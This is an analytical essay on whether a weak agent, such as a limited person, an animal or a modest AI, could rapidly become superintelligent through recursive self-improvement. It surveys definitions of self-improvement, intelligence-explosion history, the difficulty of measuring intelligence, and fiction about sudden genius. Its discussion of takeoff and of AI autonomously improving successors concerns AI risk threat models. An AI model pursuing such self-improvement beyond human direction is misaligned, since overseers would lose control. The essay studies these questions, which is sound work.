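# Could a cognitively limited agent rapidly become superintelligent by improving itself?

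## What does the question mean?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a mind could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, then use the gain to do so again. Most writers on the subject start with a machine that is already at least as capable as the people who built it. A less common question is whether a person of ordinary abilities, an animal or a modest AI system could start the same process and soon become far more intelligent than any human.

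A cognitively limited agent, or weak agent for short, begins with less ability than the people or process that could build a better one. An AI model may beat most people at most tasks and still be weak in this sense if its engineers would be better than it at designing the next model. A dog is also weak, because breeders can produce a cleverer dog and the dog doesn't know how to.

An agent improves itself when it becomes more capable by changing its own workings, or when it builds a more capable successor. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each gain also increases the ability to make the next one. The loop is the cycle in which capability produces improvements that raise capability, and the generation time is how long one cycle takes.

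The answer depends on how limited the agent is at the start, who does the improving, what changes, how much the agent improves and how quickly. If any of these is left vague, the question becomes easy to answer. Adults who learn to read improve themselves, for example, but don't become superintelligent by doing so. AI models have improved enormously since 2020, mostly through people's work. The hard question is whether an agent that starts out weak could surpass the best humans within months or years by doing the improving itself.

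### What changes

People use "self-improvement" for at least four things, the mildest of which is learning more. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that an organisation with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. In what he called "learning of type II", the method for modifying the procedure also improves. A student who memorises Spanish verbs is learning, and one who notices that self-testing works better than rereading, and studies that way from then on, has also done a little learning of type II. Neither student has changed the brain's basic learning mechanism. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, was replying to a passage in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this point, writing that a human brain's low-level learning algorithms stay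 fixed when it modifies itself.

Better tools change the agent even less. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet gets through more work than one without, but loses the advantage when the power fails. For an AI model, the equivalent is a better scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Someone can change the scaffold without changing the model. More computing power is a similar case, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does not count it as RSI at all. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he argues that a system that buys more memory does not become better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might. The distinction is probably less clear than that, because a purchase can be one step in a loop that makes AI more capable, even if it doesn't improve the agent's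 design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which AI raises economic output, the output pays for more computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable.

Rewriting its own machinery changes an agent more deeply than learning does, because learning leaves that machinery alone. But such rewriting need not produce continuing improvement. Yampolskiy imagines running an optimising program, which rewrites other programs to run faster, on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop improving. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for systems that get better at improving themselves, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

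The remaining possibility is that the agent stays as it is and builds a better successor. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, contrasts "easy RSI", in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs, with "hard RSI", in which an AI changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. Lermen explains in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the difference matters because current AI systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings. An AI that did AI research might therefore mostly curate data, tune parameters and adjust training tasks, much as human researchers do.

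The difference between rewriting oneself and building a successor is even greater for a person. Someone who built a superintelligent machine would not become any smarter, so building a successor meets the definition of self-improvement but hardly fulfills the hope of becoming smarter oneself. The difference is less clear for software. Yampolskiy points out that if a program replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, it is unclear what "self" refers to.

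Both routes need verification, which means judging whether a proposed change is an improvement. In 1959, Good asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its methods. On a narrow task, measuring its speed or counting its errors is enough. General intelligence has no such simple test because, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

### Who does the improving

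A weak machine can become a strong one without improving itself, if people improve it. Turing (1950) proposed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He estimated that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take about sixty workers fifty years, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

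Turing's child machine starts weak and may reach adult level, but most of the intelligence behind its improvement comes from the teacher and the experimenter. Turing did allow that the machine itself could produce some of the rules that steer its reasoning, such as a rule to prefer whichever method has proved quicker.

Yampolskiy similarly distinguishes direct from indirect recursive self-improvement. In direct self-improvement, the system makes all the modifications itself. His example of the indirect kind is ordinary computer science, in which people use better software to write better AI but stay the same themselves.

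AI R&D, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable, now falls between these. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, while people still supplied the goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can involve a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so any claim of autonomy has to specify how much the people do, and where.

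Whether an agent starts out weak depends on where one draws its boundary. A modest model in a laboratory full of expert engineers is one part of a strong agent, so if the model improves quickly, that is evidence about the laboratory. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is in current claims of self-improvement. For the agent to count as weak, that "self" must exclude the engineers.

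### Three weak agents

The simplest case is a person of limited ability and no special training who tries to become far more intelligent. This person has ordinary human general intelligence and can learn, read and use tools, but has no ready way to edit a brain.

An AI less skilled than its engineers would have trouble knowing what to change about itself, even though its code and settings are open to change and anyone can copy it and test the copy. It may still match or exceed its engineers at some tasks. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. A much weaker AI would fall short of skilled people both at carrying out experiments and at choosing goals.

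A cognitively limited agent could also be a simple program that understands almost nothing but has vast computing power. Yampolskiy describes a program that goes through every possible string of source code up to some length and keeps one that it can prove is an improvement. This search will find a better program if one exists within the limit and can be proved better. But there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings of exactly 1,000 bits, which is very short for a program, so Yampolskiy calls the approach theoretically optimal and computationally infeasible. The case is still useful because it separates the question of whether improvement needs intelligence from the question of whether it needs a great deal of trial and error.

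Any of these agents might make a first gain and then stall. If there is a threshold, it is the level above which gains compound instead of dying out. It could be a level of ability, or of how much each gain helps the agent make the next one.

### How far, and how fast

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Cunningham's collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), defines it as an intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A person who went from average ability to that of the greatest living physicist would still fall short of all three definitions.

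Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An agent that starts below human level must first reach that level, so the total time it takes to become superintelligent includes the time before takeoff.

"Rapid" has no settled meaning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. That definition is little help in judging how fast a single agent improves itself. Genewein and colleagues contrast transformation over months with slow shifts over decades. For a single agent, the natural reading of "rapid" seems to be months or a few years.

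An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability driven by the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, but the question here doesn't require that. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to slow growth well before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. The answer would still be yes if the curve flattened out far above the human level.

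### What "RSI" means in 2026

Writers in 2026 use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for anything from mild feedback to full automation. Two contributors to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted the uses in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. Some people, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they wrote that AI had not reached that point. In a newsletter from the same month, Clark allowed both a "maximalist" version of this kind and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds.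 Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

Cunningham and colleagues gave up the term for technical purposes. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They measure the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. This lets them separate the claim that AI could take over all of AI R&D from the claim that progress would then speed up, which is often made alongside it. Even if AI did all the R&D, progress could slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

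The loosest and strictest senses of "improving itself" are not much use for a weak agent. The loosest already includes anyone who learns to study better, while the strictest excludes a weak agent at the start by definition, because it cannot yet do the whole job. The question stays open under the intermediate sense, in which each gain makes the agent better at making the next.

### Where the idea came from

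A year after Turing proposed his child machine, Good (1951), in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but in June 2026 Anthropic did not think it could design its own successor. This may be partly because a modern model gets its abilities largely from training, so writing the code around it is only a fraction of "programming" it in Good's sense.

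By 1959 Good also had the idea of an intelligence explosion. He said that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to work designing a better one. He did not specify how good the first machine had to be, though he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size.

The version closest to starting with a weak agent came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on internet mailing lists and later the founder of a research institute on AI risk. He claimed in *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky 1999) to have invented the term "seed AI", which is usually dated to 2001, and two days later he added in *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky 1999) that he had published it more than eight months before. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent,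 then uses the added intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware with nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) treats a single seed AI becoming superintelligent as the default scenario.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* says that a seed AI would probably begin with minimal intelligence and improve over many iterations. *Milestones for GISAI*, a message from the mailing-list discussions of the time, likewise includes "unintelligent self-modification" in the first of three stages. But a program that understands its own source code is already a fairly accomplished programmer, and the definition of a seed AI does not explain how a program of minimal intelligence would gain that understanding.

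*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the best-known statement of the idea, starts with a machine that can already "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This machine is better than every human engineer at designing machines before it designs its first. Good argues that it would set off an "intelligence explosion", but his argument does not establish whether an agent that cannot yet match its own designers could reach that level.

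## Is intelligence a single quantity that can be increased?

Good's machine starts out more intelligent than every human, and a weak agent starts out less intelligent than the best humans. Both descriptions treat intelligence as something an agent can have more or less of. To say that each gain in an intelligence explosion is bigger than the last, we must also be able to compare the sizes of the gains. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that determines how large each gain is, so it helps to know which parts of the question depend on having one.

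### Ranks and amounts

A measure is ordinal if only the order of its values means anything, and cardinal if the differences or ratios between values mean something too. The finishing order of a marathon is ordinal because it shows who won but not by how much. Finishing times are cardinal because they also show whether the winner led by a second or by ten minutes. An agent can move up on an ordinal measure, but there is no fact about whether it moved up twice as far this year as last year.

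An IQ score is a rank, although it looks like an amount. Test designers give a test to a large sample of people and convert each raw score into a position on a bell curve. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and scored higher than about 98% of people.

An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>40</sup> would score that high, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. Ranking first among the eight billion people alive today would give someone an IQ of about 195. A claim that a future AI will have "an IQ of 300" therefore ranks it in a population that has never existed and does not describe what it could do.

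Because IQ scores are ranks, the average would still be 100 if everyone's reasoning improved and test designers recalibrated the tests. Equal gaps in IQ also need not reflect equal differences in ability, so the scores alone can't show that raising someone's IQ from 70 to 100 is easier than raising it past 160. The writer Ted Chiang uses that comparison in his argument against self-improving computers, which is quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*.

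Chess ratings come closer to being an amount. The difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the odds that one beats the other, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds.

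If a chess program gains 40 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its strength grows exponentially, multiplying by about 1.26 each year and by ten each decade. The program's games and results are the same on both scales. Ord complains that papers describe progress in computer chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally well have called it exponential.

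The choice of scale also changes how wide the human range looks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a human beginner at about 800 points and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. The champion's rating is about 3.6 times the beginner's, but the champion's strength is about 160,000 times as great. Neither ratio measures how many times more intelligent the champion is, even at chess.

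### Ladders and test scores

The oldest ranking of minds is the ladder of nature. Aristotle ordered living things by their powers: plants grow and reproduce, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Medieval Christian writers extended the ladder upwards through the angels to God. The ladder needs no units, because each rung has all the powers of the rung below and more. But it can't rank two creatures when each can do something the other can't, which is common among species that evolved along separate branches. Clark's nutcracker, for example, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds many of them months later, and it would probably beat most people at that task.

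The evidence for a single scale is better among humans. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that one underlying ability, which he called g, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence. A single weighted sum of a person's scores typically captures 40–60% of the variation between people across a set of tests. Estimates of g from different, independently built sets of tests correlate at above 0.95. These estimates also predict how well people do at school and at work.

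Researchers disagree about what g is. Some treat it as a cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others, following the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916, hold that every test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them, so scores would correlate even if no general ability existed. A third view is that abilities help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between scores, which hardly anyone doubts, from the claim that a single capacity produces it.

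The dispute matters for whether anyone could raise general intelligence. If g is a cause, a person who found a way to boost it would get better at everything at once. If g is an index, like a stock-market average, the only things to boost are the many abilities that go into it. The correlations are consistent with both views. They also come from comparing people, who have much the same kind of brain, so they give no reason to expect the same scale to extend down to a dog or up to a superintelligence.

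### A measure for every possible mind

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that would cover any agent at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. They then turn it into a number. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's intelligence is

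Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which by construction never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Simple environments get the most weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

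The formula gives some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to which rewards.

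The measure also has a maximum, so intelligence as it defines it can't increase without limit. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others always give none. Nobody knows how far below the maximum humans are, because K is uncomputable and a human's exact score can't be worked out.

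Legg himself treats the formula as a theoretical definition, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which he wrote with Joel Veness, calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. Doing AI research surely takes more than 100 bits to describe. A mediocre AI researcher and a superb one might therefore get almost the same score, even though a weak agent would need to progress from the first level to the second.

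A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that permanently stops rewarding an agent if it departs from some chosen behaviour. In that language, an agent that sticks to the chosen behaviour scores close to the maximum, even if the behaviour is to do nothing. In another such language, AIXI itself scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter consider these languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one and call the resulting scores "entirely subjective".

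They also prove that no agent outranks any other, if outranking means doing at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. For every agent, there is an environment that rewards it for doing what it does and punishes every alternative. Any ranking of agents therefore has to leave out some environments or give them less weight than others.

### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

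The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that restriction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and argues that measuring intelligence requires a definite range of tasks. He thinks the only range people can currently assess meaningfully is the tasks that matter to humans. He considers human intelligence itself specialised, and he would still count a system as more intelligent if it learned more efficiently than people do, or over a broader range of tasks.

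Chollet also changes what is measured, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its initial knowledge, the amount of practice it has had and how far the tasks differ from what it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks they couldn't have anticipated, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Without these allowances, a developer can produce any level of skill at a given task by adding built-in knowledge or training data. A fair test would therefore assume only the knowledge that humans have from birth, which Chollet takes to cover objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

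On this definition, most of what people call self-improvement does not increase intelligence. Someone who spends ten years learning chemistry gains a great deal of skill, but becomes more intelligent only if they also come to need fewer examples to learn something new. Of the kinds of learning that Good described, only his "type II", in which the method of learning improves, would increase intelligence.

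Requiring efficient learning seems too strict for a superintelligence. A machine that surpassed every human scientist after reading everything ever written would be just as consequential even if it had learned inefficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, describes efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter attribute the disagreement partly to time scale. A young child learns quickly but can do little, so whether the child is as intelligent as an adult depends on whether the test is given now or in twenty years.

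### The village idiot and Einstein

How much a weak agent must improve to become superintelligent depends on how wide the human range of intelligence is compared with the ranges above and below it. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that the human range is narrow. He draws a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the low end, with the last two almost touching. In everyday life, he writes, the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

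Yudkowsky's argument is about brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by perhaps a few minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributes their disagreement to a cultural gap, since he himself grew up reading stories about planet-sized computers, and he admits that relying on such stories is a fallacy.

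Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may disagree only because Yudkowsky measures how different the brains are, while Hofstadter was probably thinking of what they can achieve. A small difference in design can make a large difference in achievement, just as one misplaced character can break a program. In physics, Einstein produced general relativity, and the village idiot would produce nothing. What an agent can do is also what matters for self-improvement. If a few minor adjustments to a brain separate people who can design a better AI from people who can't, a weak agent could be very near Einstein on Yudkowsky's line and still be unable to start improving itself.

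If the range of human ability is narrow, machines should cross it quickly, and people have tested this by timing machines' progress in particular games. AI Impacts found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The evidence from Go is mixed. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that Go programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children who played with a heavy handicap to beating everyone, but only six months to go from never having won a game against a professional to being an overwhelming champion.

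We can't tell from these times how wide the range is, because they also depend on how hard people worked on the programs and how fast computers improved. But the human range in a game can be wide enough for programs to spend decades inside it, which we wouldn't expect from the picture of two almost touching points.

### Many dimensions or one

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He complains that technical people draw it as one dimension of increasing amplitude, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels. In the version on his own site, The Technium, he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

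Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. If intelligence had ten dimensions and a machine beat the best human on all ten, it would be smarter than humans by any reasonable standard, with no need to add up the scores. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also finds Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. His premise does make it hard to say which is smarter when a machine is ahead on six dimensions and behind on four, and a weak agent would probably pass through many such stages as it improved.

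*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a more careful version of the objection. It describes general intelligence almost exactly as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but it denies that any non-arbitrary method can reduce that ability to a single linear quantity. The disagreement is therefore about the weights that Legg and Hutter give to environments to get a single number. Leike and Hutter's results suggest that those weights are more arbitrary than they look.

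The usual reply is that abilities go together in practice, so the choice of weights makes little difference. The correlations Spearman found among humans support this. Researchers have now looked for the same pattern in language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

An early analysis of 29 models found several factors, the largest of which, comprehension, explained 33% of the variation that the scores had in common (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Ilić and Gignac (2024) later found one general factor behind most of the variation in a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor in scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer analysed how the pattern has changed across generations of models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity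 in six domains.

| Analysis | Who took the tests | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human test batteries, as Krakauer reports them | People | Various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
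| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 77% |

The studies use different statistical methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Still, the general factor looks at least as strong in AI models as in people.

Models' scores on different tests correlate partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore repeated his analysis after subtracting the trend over time, and most of the factor remained. Scores may also correlate because most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, and nobody works to raise the human population's test scores on anything like the same scale.

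The general factor may be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contained only four models, however, and he says the change can't be confirmed statistically. When he removed the general factor, he found that models unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science, and relatively worse at school arithmetic and routine coding.

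*AGC-Bench* gives another reason to doubt that a single factor fully explains intelligence. Its creativity factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they measured with letter-string puzzles. This is consistent with a second broad ability alongside reasoning, although one kind of puzzle is a limited measure of reasoning.

Even a perfect general factor would be compatible with very uneven abilities. A correlation between two tests means that models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, whatever the average score on each. If every model recalled facts better than any human but learned from its own mistakes worse than a toddler, and the better models were slightly better at both, one factor could explain all the variation between models, but each would still be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange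 Intelligence* predicts that AI will be like this, with superhuman performance in some domains, subhuman performance in others, and surprising errors that few humans would make.

The correlations between test scores also reflect how people have built models so far, largely by training bigger ones on more data, which tends to raise every score. A weak agent that adjusted itself to do better on one test might raise only that score. The correlations are therefore decent evidence that a broad improvement is possible, but much weaker evidence that an agent improving itself would find one.

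### When a measure goes to infinity

Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion usually have a variable for AI capability, and their conclusions often depend on how fast it grows. Ord points out that the meaning of this variable is very unclear. People don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign to the ranks. He works out which conclusions still hold if different numbers are chosen.

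Whether AI capability grows faster than exponentially depends on how it is measured, as Ord notes. If capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, its growth is faster than exponential, because an exponential grows by the same percentage every month. But the logarithm of that capability, the kind of scale Elo uses for chess, grows roughly in proportion to the square of the time, which is slower than exponential. A headline that AI progress has "gone super-exponential" therefore means little without a reason to prefer the scale it uses.

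Whether growth reaches infinity by a finite date depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, so does the other. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, meaning a date at which its curve goes vertical, the other has one too. He thinks a real singularity is much harder to get than the usual models suggest, mainly because the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

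Some measures aren't similar, however, and one can go to infinity while nothing extraordinary happens to the system. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every ten tasks. At 99% it makes one every hundred tasks, and at 99.9% every thousand. At 100% the time between mistakes is infinite. A graph of that time would shoot up to a singularity even though the percentage only rose from 99.9 to 100. A pocket calculator, for practical purposes, already gets 100% of short multiplications right, so its time between mistakes on them is already infinite.

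Ord calls such cases "coordinate singularities", a term from physics. Early descriptions of a black hole had a singularity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates. An infinite time between mistakes is like the singularity at the edge, a harmless result of the measure chosen.

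METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. It is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model could do the kinds of computer task in METR's test perfectly and for any length of time. The model might still be less creative than a person or worse at learning on the job, and another system might handle much harder tasks with far less computing power.

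The same trick works in reverse on Legg and Hutter's measure, which can't exceed 1. We can define a new measure as 1 divided by the gap between an agent's score and AIXI's top score. This measure has no ceiling, because Leike and Hutter prove that computable programs can come arbitrarily close to the top score. As an agent closed the remaining gap, the new measure would go to infinity while its original score hardly changed. Whether a measure has a finite ceiling or goes to infinity is therefore no evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

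### What is left of the question

If intelligence has no single scale, some questions about whether a weak agent could become superintelligent have no definite answer. For example, whether it could become a thousand times more intelligent depends on the scale used. Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition has the same problem, because the two distances might compare very differently on a scale of brain design than on a scale of scientific achievement.

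Defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains mostly avoids the need to treat intelligence as a single quantity. The definition requires ranking performance within each domain, but not weighing one domain against another. Judging whether a system is "greatly" better does require measuring the gap, but many domains have their own units, such as the odds of winning a game, the number of errors in a thousand diagnoses or the cost of designing a chip. People can disagree about which domains to include, but the disagreement wouldn't matter if a system were far ahead on every reasonable list. "Rapid" is easier to define, because measuring time in months doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

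It is harder to establish whether gains compound, because the measured strength of the loop depends on the units used. An elasticity relates percentage changes, and a percentage change in a quantity differs from the percentage change in its logarithm. The safest units are things that the loop uses or produces. For example, one could record how many days an agent needs to find a change that cuts the cost of training its successor by 1%, and whether the successor finds the next such change in fewer days. If an agent's benchmark scores kept rising while each such cut took longer than the last, the agent would be improving, but its gains would not be compounding.

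There could be a minimum ability below which gains from self-improvement die out, even if intelligence has no units, because a minimum only requires that levels of ability can be ranked. But if intelligence has several dimensions, the minimum is unlikely to be a single level. An agent might need to be good enough at programming, good enough at judging whether a change has helped, and persistent enough to keep going, and strength in one might only partly make up for weakness in another. A weak agent could then be well above the minimum in programming and still fail because it couldn't tell which of its changes were improvements.

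## What do stories of sudden genius assume, and do people show anything like it?

In most stories about sudden genius, something raises the hero's intelligence, and memory, reasoning, language skills and often fighting ability all improve together, as if a single dial controlled them. These stories ignore the possibility that improving oneself takes several separate abilities. Psychologists have been trying to raise human intelligence for about a century, so we can compare the stories with results in real people.

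### How superhuman intelligence became imaginable

Critics generally treat J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) as the first fiction about superhuman intelligence. Chiang, in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford’s Innovative Work*, asks why nobody wrote one earlier. Nobody expected a human to climb the medieval ladder of nature and turn into an angel. Lamarck later suggested that species grow more complex over time, and Darwin popularized the idea of evolution. Darwin described a branching process with no goal, but most people pictured a line. Before that, Chiang thinks, nobody could imagine humanity as a point on a line that kept going.

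In the 1880s Francis Galton, Darwin's half-cousin, began timing people's reactions to gauge their mental ability, and by 1905 Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for measuring children's intelligence. The idea that intelligence varies along a single scale therefore owes a good deal to a popular misreading of Darwin and to a young science whose validity people still dispute. The idea may still be right, but the novelists who used it had very little evidence for it.

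In Beresford's story, Ginger Stott, a famous cricketer, wants a son without any habits because he thinks such a boy would be perfectly coachable. His wife, Ellen Mary, wants this too, and their son Victor is born a genius. Chiang traces the idea to maternal impression, a once-popular medical theory that a pregnant woman's state of mind shapes her child. The narrator says that habit has held back human evolution, so a child without habits has nothing to hold him back. Chiang finds this logic unclear.

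Victor reads through the local squire's library and dismisses it as elementary, but he does nothing to make himself cleverer. He also has no practical sense, and ignores a warning that ignorant people may resort to force. Glenn (2023) writes in *SEMIOPUNK (3)* that the reader is left to suspect that a clergyman murders him. Olaf Stapledon seems to have noticed Victor's lack of practical sense. The hero of his novel *Odd John* (1935) learns to fight as soon as he meets a bully and decides early that he will need money.

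### When someone else turns the dial

In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), every creature with a brain becomes more intelligent at once, though nobody set out to make this happen. The change comes when the Earth moves out of a force field that had inhibited brains for millions of years, according to EBSCO's *Brain Wave by Poul Anderson*. Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted* describes a rabbit working out how to leave its trap, a schoolboy getting halfway to differential calculus during his algebra homework, and pigs learning to open gates.

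Anderson is more careful than most about what an increase in intelligence does not change. One character points out that a Kalahari bushman would laugh at an intelligence test that left out finding water. Another says that basic personality doesn't change. Many people use their new intelligence to build better arguments for their old superstitions, and a cult leader gathers thousands of followers. The farmhand Archie Brock, who had always thought himself a bit dim, becomes much cleverer, but so does everyone else, and an equal increase for everyone leaves the weakest people still the weakest. By the end, the geniuses are leaving for space and people like Archie will inherit the Earth.

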